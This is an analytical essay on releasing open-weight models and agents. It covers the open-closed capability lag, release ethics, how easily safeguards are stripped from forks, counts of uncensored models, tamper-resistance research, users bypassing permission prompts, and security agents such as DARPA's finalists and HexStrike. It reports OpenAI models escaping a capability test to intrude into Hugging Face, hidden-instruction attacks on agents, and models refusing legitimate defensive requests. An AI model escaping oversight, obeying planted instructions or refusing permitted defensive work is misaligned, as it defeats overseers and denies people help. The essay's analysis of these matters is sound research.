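NTIA recommended that the government track how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, and several organisations now estimate this. They usually take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it.

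| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI, a research institute, bases its general figure on an index of many tests. The average gap was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the cyber gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The later estimate, on the page *Open-weight models*, places the best open model, GLM-5.3, at the upper end of AISI's range. The two groups use different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

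All these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. If that applied to Epoch's general estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. The choice of harness could also skew the estimates in either direction. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, points out that evaluators run coding tasks in a very simple harness, while people use these models in the elaborate ones they were trained with.

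An average can also hide a large gap on the hardest tasks. In the same British and American test that found Kimi K3 willing to help attackers, it was well behind the leading US models at developing working attacks on Chrome, even though it was the best open model so far. This gap doesn't matter for the programmer, because sorting newsletters is easy and downloadable models have been able to do it for some time. But if a developer's agent depends on the hardest skills, most of its abilities might be available soon while the dangerous one is not.

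Delaying a release can still help defenders even when open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the narrowing gap gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. If defenders have only four months, a developer who publishes three months early takes away most of that time.

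### "Someone else will do it"

The lag makes the programmer's excuse look stronger, because her refusal seems to achieve nothing if an equivalent agent will appear within months whatever she does.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because another scientist would otherwise take it. Glover accepts that consequences matter here, and he is wary of people who refuse only to avoid personal involvement when the refusal helps nobody. But he thinks the excuse is true less often than people suppose, because an act has side effects, including its influence on what others do. In AI, a respected developer who publishes may persuade hesitant developers that publishing is normal.

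The excuse also treats "probably" as "certainly" and "eventually" as "now". Suppose a release does harm *h* each month for *T* months. If the programmer withholds her agent, someone else publishes an equivalent with probability *p* after a delay of *t* months. The harm her release can be expected to add is then:

**Added harm = h[(1 − p)T + pt]**

The first term covers the chance that nobody replaces her, and the second covers the wait if someone does. With 10 units of harm a month over two years, a 90% chance of replacement and a six-month delay, the added harm is 10 × (2.4 + 5.4) = 78 units. The release does 240 units of harm in total, so withholding it would be expected to prevent about a third, even though she is very probably right that someone else will publish. The added harm is zero only if replacement is certain and immediate. The formula assumes that the replacement is as harmful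 as her release. If the replacement would lack her safeguards, withholding prevents less harm and could even increase it. If her agent does more good than harm, *h* is negative and the delay reduces that benefit.

Her prediction about other developers may be correct for a bad reason, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each judges independently whether it would do good, the action goes ahead if even one of them favours it. The decision therefore falls to the most optimistic person, who is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

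Suppose an agent would do more harm than good, and each of the *n* developers able to publish it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that none of them publishes it is 0.9ⁿ.

| Developers who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

None of the developers became less careful as the group grew. If the programmer is one of ten and holds back, there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will release the agent. Each of the ten can truthfully say that someone else will probably release it. But the 61% comes entirely from the other developers' chances of being wrong, so it gives the programmer no reason to think that the release is a good idea. Her refusal would also still prevent the release in 39% of cases.

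The table assumes that developers' errors are independent, but real developers' errors are not, because developers read the same papers and often use the same tests. If all ten would make the same mistake, the chance of release stays at 10%, so the true figure for a group of ten is probably between 10% and 65%.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position move towards the decision the group would make together, perhaps by sharing their evidence or taking a vote. If six of the ten had to agree, the chance of a harmful release in this example would fall to about 0.015%. Someone who can't consult the others can still ask why nobody has published such an agent yet. It is strong evidence against the idea if nine capable developers considered it and declined, but not if they never thought of it. The programmer often won't know which is true.

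Deferring to a group has drawbacks, since groups are slow and can share a prejudice against openness. When any one member can block a release, the curse works in reverse and good releases become too rare. In open-source software, nobody can stop a developer from uploading code, so one overcautious developer rarely prevents a good agent from being released. If each of the other nine developers has a 90% chance of recognising a beneficial release, the chance that all nine miss it is one in a billion.

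### When the baseline rises

Suppose a developer decides she may publish anything that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. Once she publishes an agent, its risk becomes part of the baseline, and the next developer applies the same rule to the new total. If ten releases each add 10%, the risk rises from 100 units to 259, even though every developer measured the added risk correctly.

NTIA's third condition works this way, since it counts only the risk that future weights would add to that from weights already released. Something similar can happen when open developers use closed models as their baseline. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved its open-weight model GPT-OSS partly because it was behind the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. But a closed model is available only as a service, so it shows what customers can do under a provider's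 supervision, not what people can already do with a copy they control. A rule of staying behind closed models also sets no upper limit on capability. As closed models improve, the rule permits stronger open ones, including some that their developers would have refused to publish a few years earlier.

Glover's bandit example fits this case better than it fits the weapons scientist. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit stole one person's lunch, he would plainly have harmed someone. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers have nothing to eat. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each act counts as causing its share of the harm, even if nobody could detect its effect alone. By that reasoning,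 a developer whose release adds an imperceptible amount of risk still counts as having increased the risk.

The reply is that a baseline describes what people can do, so it has to change when that changes. If an agent as capable as the programmer's is free to download and just as easy to install, withholding hers doesn't deny the thief any capability. Judging her release against what was available in 2023 would credit her refusal with preventing harm that it can no longer prevent. It could also lead her to withhold safeguards from people who are already running something worse.

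The reply is right about a single release. To find out what her agent would change, the programmer has to compare it with what exists today, at the level of availability that matters for the people she is worried about. But someone can accept that comparison for each release and still object to the combined effect of ten. Judging a series of releases requires a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a particular date. If one developer made all ten releases in the example, she added 159 units, and describing each release as a 10% increase hides that total.

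When ten different developers each add to what is available, none is responsible for the whole increase, and none may know how large it is. Someone else has to track the total, which is a reason for the government monitoring that NTIA proposed. The monitoring should also record decreases, because the baseline can fall. Software companies repair flaws, mail providers improve their checks, and an agent that could empty mailboxes in January may be useless by June. A developer who cites that agent in July as proof that the capability is already available should first check that it still works.

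## Which safeguards survive a fork

Critics of release would tell the programmer that her approval prompt and folder limit won't last, because anyone can fork the agent and remove them. They are right, but their objection covers three acts with very different consequences. A user might get tired of the prompts and set his own copy to approve everything. A developer might make a stripped copy by editing the code to remove the prompts. Someone might then distribute that copy, with an installer and a new name, to people who couldn't have made it themselves.

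Switching off the prompts mostly endangers the user's own inbox. Making a stripped copy takes some skill, and a developer with that skill could instead have adapted a free agent that never had the prompts, so she gains little by stripping this one. Distributing the copy is more serious, because people without that skill can then use it. Suppose 5,000 thieves could use an email agent that came with an installer, but only 200 of them could edit its code. If all 200 made stripped copies, a single upload would raise the number of thieves with an agent that works through stolen mailboxes without asking for confirmation from 200 to 5,000. Even if each of the 200 had only a 1% chance of uploading a copy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%.

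Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, makes the same distinction for AI models. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but offering stripped models to anyone who wants them makes them available to far more people.

### What comes off and what doesn't

One way to sort safeguards is by whether the capability still works once the safeguard is deleted. For example, a model runs just as well without a separate filter. Users who download the filter with the weights can choose not to run it, but they can't turn off a filter on the provider's machines.

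Users can remove the programmer's sandbox just as easily, since they control it, and removing it lets an agent do more. They can remove approval prompts, activity logs and watermarking code for the same reason. A licence condition stays attached to every copy but doesn't change what the software does.

If the company hosting the agent's model limits each account to 20 mailboxes a day, changing the agent's code won't raise that limit. But a thief can connect his fork to a different model, so the limit restrains him only to the extent that the company's model is better than the ones he can run himself. The hosted model has no useful advantage for sorting email, but the leading American models still had a large advantage over Kimi K3 for attacking browsers. Limits at the mail service are harder to escape, because every fork has to go through the service to read or send the victim's mail.

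People can remove the safeguards on current open-weight models quickly and cheaply, even though trained refusals have no separate file to delete and are spread through the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article that appeared in The Irish Times, reports a May 2026 test in which the newspaper found this. Removing a model's inclination to refuse leaves its abilities intact. In September, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, the best open model in Epoch AI's cyber comparison, with its restrictions removed. According to Stokel-Walker, the model complied with every harmful request in the set.

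Someone who forks the code can't simply switch on a capability that the developer never built. If the programmer's agent can draft replies but has no function for sending them, a thief has to write that function. This wouldn't delay him long, since free code for sending mail is easy to find and a coding model could probably add it for him. Leaving out a part that is harder to build would delay him more. For example, a developer could publish the harness from the clearbluejar test without the checking stage that removed most of the false alarms. That would withhold something that took expertise to design from honest users as well as thieves.

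### How far stripped models have spread

Nobody seems to have counted copies of agents with their safeguards removed, but several people have counted such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an academic study of how criminals use uncensored models, searched more than 700,000 models there. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census by an AI security company, searched by keyword, followed the most prolific accounts and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. Stokel-Walker's article gives simpler totals, as does WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, which carries a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

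| Count | Date | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Up to March 2025 | Stripped models | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models stripped with one common technique | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with tags that mean stripped | More than 6,500 |

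The totals aren't directly comparable because each count defines a stripped model differently, and 10a Labs counts uploads, so the same model under two names counts twice. The growth is still clear. WXXI News reports about 600 models in its category in 2024, a tenth of the figure for May 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that the number of newly created stripped models rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025.

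Downloads are harder to interpret. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per stripped model, or about 179 million in total. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models between November 2023 and March 2026. The first total is about 6% of the second, but the two sources cover different periods and choose their models differently. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since an automated system can fetch the same model repeatedly. The comparison suggests that stripped models are a small but not negligible share of downloads.

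The census by 10a Labs has the best evidence on how distribution works. It found at least 1,055 accounts that had made stripped models and at least 1,011 that had repackaged them, usually by compressing them to run on an ordinary computer. Only 24% of the makers also repackaged models. Most makers published only one model, whereas three repackaging accounts produced 52% of all the copies. Other people's accounts hosted about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models. Taking down an original therefore leaves any copies available, so a platform that wants to enforce its rules has to find those as well.

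10a Labs also searched GitHub for programs that use or recommend stripped models, and found 1,643. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. About 30 new programs appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

The rise in programs began in mid-2025, as a catalogue that installs a model with a single command was maturing. Automated tools for stripping models became popular months later, in November, and the output of new stripped models went from about 89 a month to about 338. The rise in programs therefore coincided with easier installation and preceded the jump in supply, as one would expect if distribution is the step that matters most. This is only a correlation, and the automated tools have since weakened the distinction between making stripped models and distributing them, because people who can strip a model themselves don't need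 a distributor. The number of makers of stripped models grew from about 640 to over 1,055 once the tools were available.

Some distributors let people use stripped models without installing them. 10a Labs counted 110 programs that mention Telegram, a messaging app where people can chat with a stripped model. SC Media reports that a start-up sells access to stripped models through a web browser and hasn't yet set up robust identity checks.

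It is unclear how much harm this does, because the models mostly run on people's own computers. WXXI News could offer only anecdotes, including people who made pornography and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives. It also described legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating possible attacks for law enforcement.

### Safeguards designed to last

If refusals can be removed because the model still has the underlying ability, a developer could try to keep the model from acquiring that ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and others on the same collection without material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a keyword list,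 about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restore those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the filtered models with a public test on fairly harmless biology that stands in for the dangerous kind. On one form of the test the models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge seemed unharmed. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, or rounds of adjustments to the weights, on about 300 million tokens of text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had typically failed within several hundred steps.

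Filtering also held up when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the same training quickly undid another safeguard. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore less likely to weaken the safeguard by accident. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this failed and often raised their scores on the test.

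Ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be finding good training material. The test and its accompanying data cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble. Their models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and weren't trained as assistants, so it is still unclear whether filtering works as well in a model people would choose to use.

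Safeguards have tended to prove less durable than claimed when outsiders test them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testing supports only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues also tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. Every model lost its safeguards to at least one form of tampering while keeping most of its general ability. Three months later, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached a similarly discouraging conclusion about recent defences.

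TamperBench tested whether models kept refusing, so it doesn't overturn the result on filtering. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that it is far too early to dismiss tamper-resistant designs and that developers should invest more in them. They also note that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS with the refusals stripped out have appeared since its release. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI had filtered dangerous material out of the model's training data, and removing the refusals doesn't teach the model what the data left out. Outsiders can't easily judge how much protection filtering gives, because developers who mention it have published few details. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

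An agent can get around the filtering of training data more easily than a bare model can, because its harness routinely looks things up and adds them to the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions based on biology papers and included the relevant abstract in the prompt, the models answered well. A second safeguard, added after training, made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. The researchers note that a person who can find the information by searching may gain little from a model that repeats it.

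The programmer can't filter dangerous knowledge out of her harness, because it contains none. Filtering training data worked for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. But models trained without toxic text weren't consistently harder to tamper with, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suppresses knowledge much better than inclinations. Reading stolen email for bank details takes no rare knowledge. Restoring missing knowledge to a model also takes data and computing, while removing an approval check from a harness may take an edit to a few lines of code.

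### Whether people leave safeguards on

A safeguard that can be removed may still stay in place for most users. Most office workers who install the email agent will never look at its code. For them, the question is whether enough users will leave the prompts on, which is the programmer's third premise. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval about 20% of the time, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

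The same study sampled nearly a million actions by agents that run on Anthropic's models, including agents built by other developers. About 80% of the actions seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Because the study counts actions rather than agents, a few very active agents can affect the percentages more than many that act rarely.

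In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. Users approved 97% of the prompts they did get.

Approving 97% of prompts could be sensible if nearly all the commands are safe. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They had none of their own files at stake, which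 may have made them careless, and Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, so it had an interest in the result.

Suppose 1,000 people run the email agent without safeguards and lose ten inboxes a year in total, with each loss starting from one dangerous command that a check could catch. At the testers' rate, approval prompts would save one or two of those inboxes, while the automatic check would save about nine. Users can therefore leave a safeguard on and still get very little protection from it.

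The result also depends on how many new users turn the safeguards off. In the hypothetical harm calculation, the limit was about 3.3 new users for every switcher when 5% of new users ran the agent without safeguards. If a quarter of them did, the limit would fall to two. Anthropic's figure of a quarter is a share of sessions, so the share of users could be higher or lower.

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default, so users who ran it without approval had chosen to. In August Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans to an automatic check, which lets routine actions through and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The company Gusto adopted the automatic check because constant approval prompts were pushing engineers to bypass checks entirely. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged,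 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users weren't randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

If a user turns off the harness's checks, whatever resistance was trained into the model remains. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. With permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, but a gap that wide suggests that an agent's safety without permission checks depends heavily on which model the user connects to it.

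Most of the detailed evidence comes from people who write software with one company's product. People who use an open-source agent to manage their email may be more cautious, or much less patient with prompts, but comparable figures for them don't seem to exist.

### Accidents and misuse need separate answers

The fork argument does little to weaken the programmer's claim that the safeguards prevent accidents. A user who is afraid of losing her email has no reason to look for a copy without them. The safeguards are more likely to fail because she turned them off or stopped reading the confirmation prompts. The programmer can address both problems by having the default check interrupt only when an action looks risky, and by writing that check into the code instead of the model's instructions. Some careless users will still install a copy without safeguards because a friend told them it was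 faster.

Whether most users keep the safeguards on hardly matters for preventing misuse, because even if 99% do, the thieves may be among the 1% who don't. Limits set by the fork's model and email providers may still stop a determined attacker, and so may leaving a hard-to-rebuild component out of the release.

She should therefore estimate how many attackers publication would add by imagining a copy with the safeguards removed and an easy installer included, and preferably test such a copy before release.

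## Security agents: what defenders and attackers gain

An agent that searches software for flaws is useful to attackers as published, whereas a thief would first have to strip the safeguards from the programmer's email agent. Suppose the security agent examines a mail server and finds a malformed message that makes the server crash. A maintainer of the server's code needs that message and the faulty lines to write a patch that fixes the flaw. An attacker needs the same information to start building an attack.

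The maintainer then has to write the patch, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it, and every organisation that runs the server has to install it. The attacker has to turn a crash into control of the machine, which can be much harder, and then find organisations that haven't installed the patch.

### The race to patch

In August 2025, a flaw became public in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that companies use to manage access to their networks. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, found 28,000 exposed systems one week and nearly 8,000 the next, according to Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* (2025). If the number kept falling at that rate, about 2,300 would remain after another week. An attacker who needed ten minutes to build an attack would have all 28,000 targets, compared with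 about 2,300 for one who needed two weeks. Faster patching reduces the number of targets for every attacker, whatever tools they use.

If an agent finds a flaw that nobody knew about, no patch exists yet, so the outcome depends on whether defenders or attackers run the agent first. Maintainers can have the advantage, since they can scan new code before they publish it. But open-source projects are short of money and people, so a maintainer may struggle to check a hundred candidate flaws before an attacker finds one that works.

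A cheap agent that a beginner can run helps petty criminals more than intelligence services, but it also helps a volunteer who maintains a program alone. If the agent also writes the patch, it helps the volunteer more than the criminal, who never had to write one.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year competition to produce agents that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and each won $2 million. To accept the prizes and compete in the final, they had to agree to publish their systems afterwards under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the formal definition of open source (DARPA, 2024). DARPA wanted software developers and defenders to get the technology sooner.

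The finalists' agreement to publish therefore came a year before anyone could test the finished systems. In the semifinal, the entrants had together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. The programme's manager said DARPA hadn't known beforehand whether the idea would work. The advantage of deciding early is that a team that wins with a valuable system can't keep it secret. But DARPA described no check between the final and publication that would let someone hold back a system that proved more dangerous than expected.

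DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives fuller reasons for open release. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that finding and patching flaws by current methods is slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce, while adversaries use AI to strengthen their attacks. He expected the published systems to give defenders an advantage. These are good reasons for defenders to have such systems, but they don't explain why attackers, who could download the same code on the same day, would gain less.

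The final took place in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe its design using the organisers' records and the teams' code. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours with nobody operating them. They examined 53 projects based on widely used software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

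The scoring favoured repair. A system could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. The organisers tested each patch against every team's triggering inputs. Later submissions earned fewer points, and a team that submitted many wrong answers on a project lost part of its score for that project. Teams in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had also built attacks on each other's software. This time nobody earned points for a working attack, although the triggering inputs are the part of the output an attacker would want.

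Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. By DARPA's count, they also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that specialists later reproduced 27 candidate issues, but some didn't count as security problems under the affected projects' own rules.

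DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. Team Atlanta's winning system used about $103,000, or nearly $2,000 per project, based on the budget shares that Zhang and colleagues report. DARPA may define a task more narrowly than a project, but a maintainer shouldn't expect the winner's results for $152.

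Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same planted flaws to see how much the systems added to existing methods. Fuzzing, which predates language models, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. The competition systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, and the researchers credit most of that gain to language models. An attacker with standard tools could therefore already have found about half the planted flaws, so the systems mainly help with finding the rest.

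The patches were less reliable than the discoveries. Anyone can confirm a triggering input by running it, but a patch can stop the crash and leave the underlying flaw in place. The two highest-scoring teams got 84% and 79% of their patches right, while two others got 32% and 23%. In another post on the same blog, Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation reports that 20–40% of 630 AI-generated patches were wrong on manual review, even though they had passed every automated check. Patching should favour defenders, but it is also the feature that most needs a skilled person to check it, and attackers lose nothing when a patch is wrong.

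### What the published systems have found since

After the final, DARPA offered the finalists more money to look for flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste gives separate totals for three of the teams, but these totals probably overlap with the 83.

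| Team | Flaws found | Where | Fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 projects | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 projects | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Linux kernel and other software | Not stated |

The first two teams have found 87 flaws, and maintainers have fixed 45 of them. The fixes benefit people who use the software, but the discoveries are weak evidence for publishing the systems, because the teams had built the systems themselves and could have done the same work with private code.

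Anyone could download the seven published systems, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them all "largely unusable outside their original teams" because each depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which no longer exists. Chin and colleagues then built a framework that runs the systems on local machines, moved the winning system onto it and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. Team Atlanta used the same framework to make the 25 finds in the table.

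The open licences made this possible by letting other people adapt the code. But the framework removes the same obstacle for attackers. Any measurement of the release's effects should therefore start from March 2026, when the framework was published, because before then an attacker would have had nearly as much trouble with the code as a hospital would.

Hospitals and utilities face other obstacles too. Theori, the team that came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators think their own security staff are sufficient, and others are interested but can't get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, has had more success with medical devices. It worked with the US health department and fixed many flaws, but had to build an entirely new system. Criminals don't need permission to try a new tool, so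 they may start using the same release sooner.

### Misuse and the DARPA release

In its announcements, DARPA mentions that adversaries use AI but doesn't discuss how they might misuse the published systems. The only condition it states for the release is an open-source licence, which can't restrict what people use the code for.

The organisers had specialists check the real flaws found in the competition and report them to maintainers, and Zhang and colleagues left the details out of their paper. These precautions protect against a leak of those flaws, but not against someone using the published code to find others.

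In an ethics appendix, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing how the systems work could help people build malicious ones. They reply that the systems both find and repair flaws, and compare the systems to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source projects. They argue that such tools improve security because defenders can find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them.

The comparison with OSS-Fuzz overlooks that Google runs that service for the projects it tests, so someone is looking for flaws even when maintainers don't have time. A team that publishes a tool can't ensure that maintainers run it before attackers do. The repair function doesn't help with this, since an attacker can ignore it. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, similarly told Cybersecurity Dive that the tools were a significant opportunity for security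 professionals and a potential advantage for attackers.

### HexStrike AI

Muhammad Osama published HexStrike AI on GitHub as an open-source harness that connects models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 security tools. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Weaponize HexStrike AI* (2025) says the tool's website promotes it as a way to speed up authorised security testing, bug bounty hunting and hacking contests. It includes agents that gather information about flaws and develop exploits for them. Unlike those of the DARPA systems, its published descriptions don't emphasise writing patches.

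On 2 September 2025 the security company Check Point warned that criminals were interested in HexStrike-AI. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) describes posts on criminal forums, within hours of the tool's release, about using it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, including the one behind the Shadowserver counts. The posters claimed that it saved a lot of time. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) reports Check Point's estimate that such a tool could cut the time to develop an attack from "days or weeks" to under ten minutes. If that were true, an attacker ready that much sooner could have found 28,000 exposed systems instead of 2,300.

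The evidence that attackers had used HexStrike was weaker than the headlines suggested. SC Media's article first states that criminals used it to exploit the Citrix flaws, but later describes only forum discussions about doing so. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that Check Point's researcher posted screenshots of messages from "alleged threat actors". People on such forums have reasons to exaggerate, including selling what they claim to have. Attackers were certainly exploiting the most serious Citrix flaw, but they had started before it became public on 26 August, so attacks on it don't show that anyone had used HexStrike. Nobody seems to have publicly identified a confirmed victim of a HexStrike attack at the time.

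The dates raise another doubt. According to SC Media, HexStrike 6.0 was released about two weeks before Check Point's warning. The Citrix flaws became public only one week before the warning, so criminals couldn't have discussed using that version against them within hours of its release. They may have done so within hours of the flaws' disclosure, or about a week after the release, either of which would still be fast.

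Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) reports that most forum activity comes from relatively unsophisticated people, while more capable attackers leave far fewer traces there. The HexStrike posts could therefore be boasts from people who never got it to work, and skilled attackers could have used it without posting about it.

Osama did not answer SC Media's questions, but HexStrike replied to Check Point on LinkedIn that the project existed to help defenders and researchers test and strengthen their systems, "not to fuel malicious activity", and that defenders needed the same level of automation as attackers. As reported, the reply included no figures on who uses HexStrike and no mention of any safeguard against unauthorised use. HexStrike normally uses hosted models, and the companies that host them may still refuse some requests, unless the user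 connects a different model.

### When a safeguard stops the defender

Refusals can also stop people who are defending their own systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an autonomous agent inside its internal network, and staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the records to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

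The staff turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which kept stolen passwords and other sensitive material inside the company. They reconstructed the intrusion in hours, though they would have expected it to take days. Their use of GLM-5.2 attracted more attention than the intrusion, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

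Before it knew who its attacker was, Hugging Face pointed out that its own investigators were bound by usage policies and the attacker was not. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the attacking agents were its own models, which had escaped during a test of their abilities. Because OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for that test, the case is poor evidence of what criminals can get from models. It is still good evidence that defenders may be unable to get some of the help they need.

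Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has a commercial interest in recommending, as its disclosure did, that companies have a capable model ready to run on their own machines. But the disclosure also said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue went further and called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted in the same article, thought AI companies should instead control who gets which abilities. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted users, but only after the intrusion.

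*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refuse to help defenders. It used 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and the open-weight Llama least, at 6.6%.

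The models often refused work that defenders need to do. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They also refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. When students said they were authorised, the models refused 21.8% of their requests, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these claims and sent the requests again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to refuse requests with such claims more often because attackers often make them.

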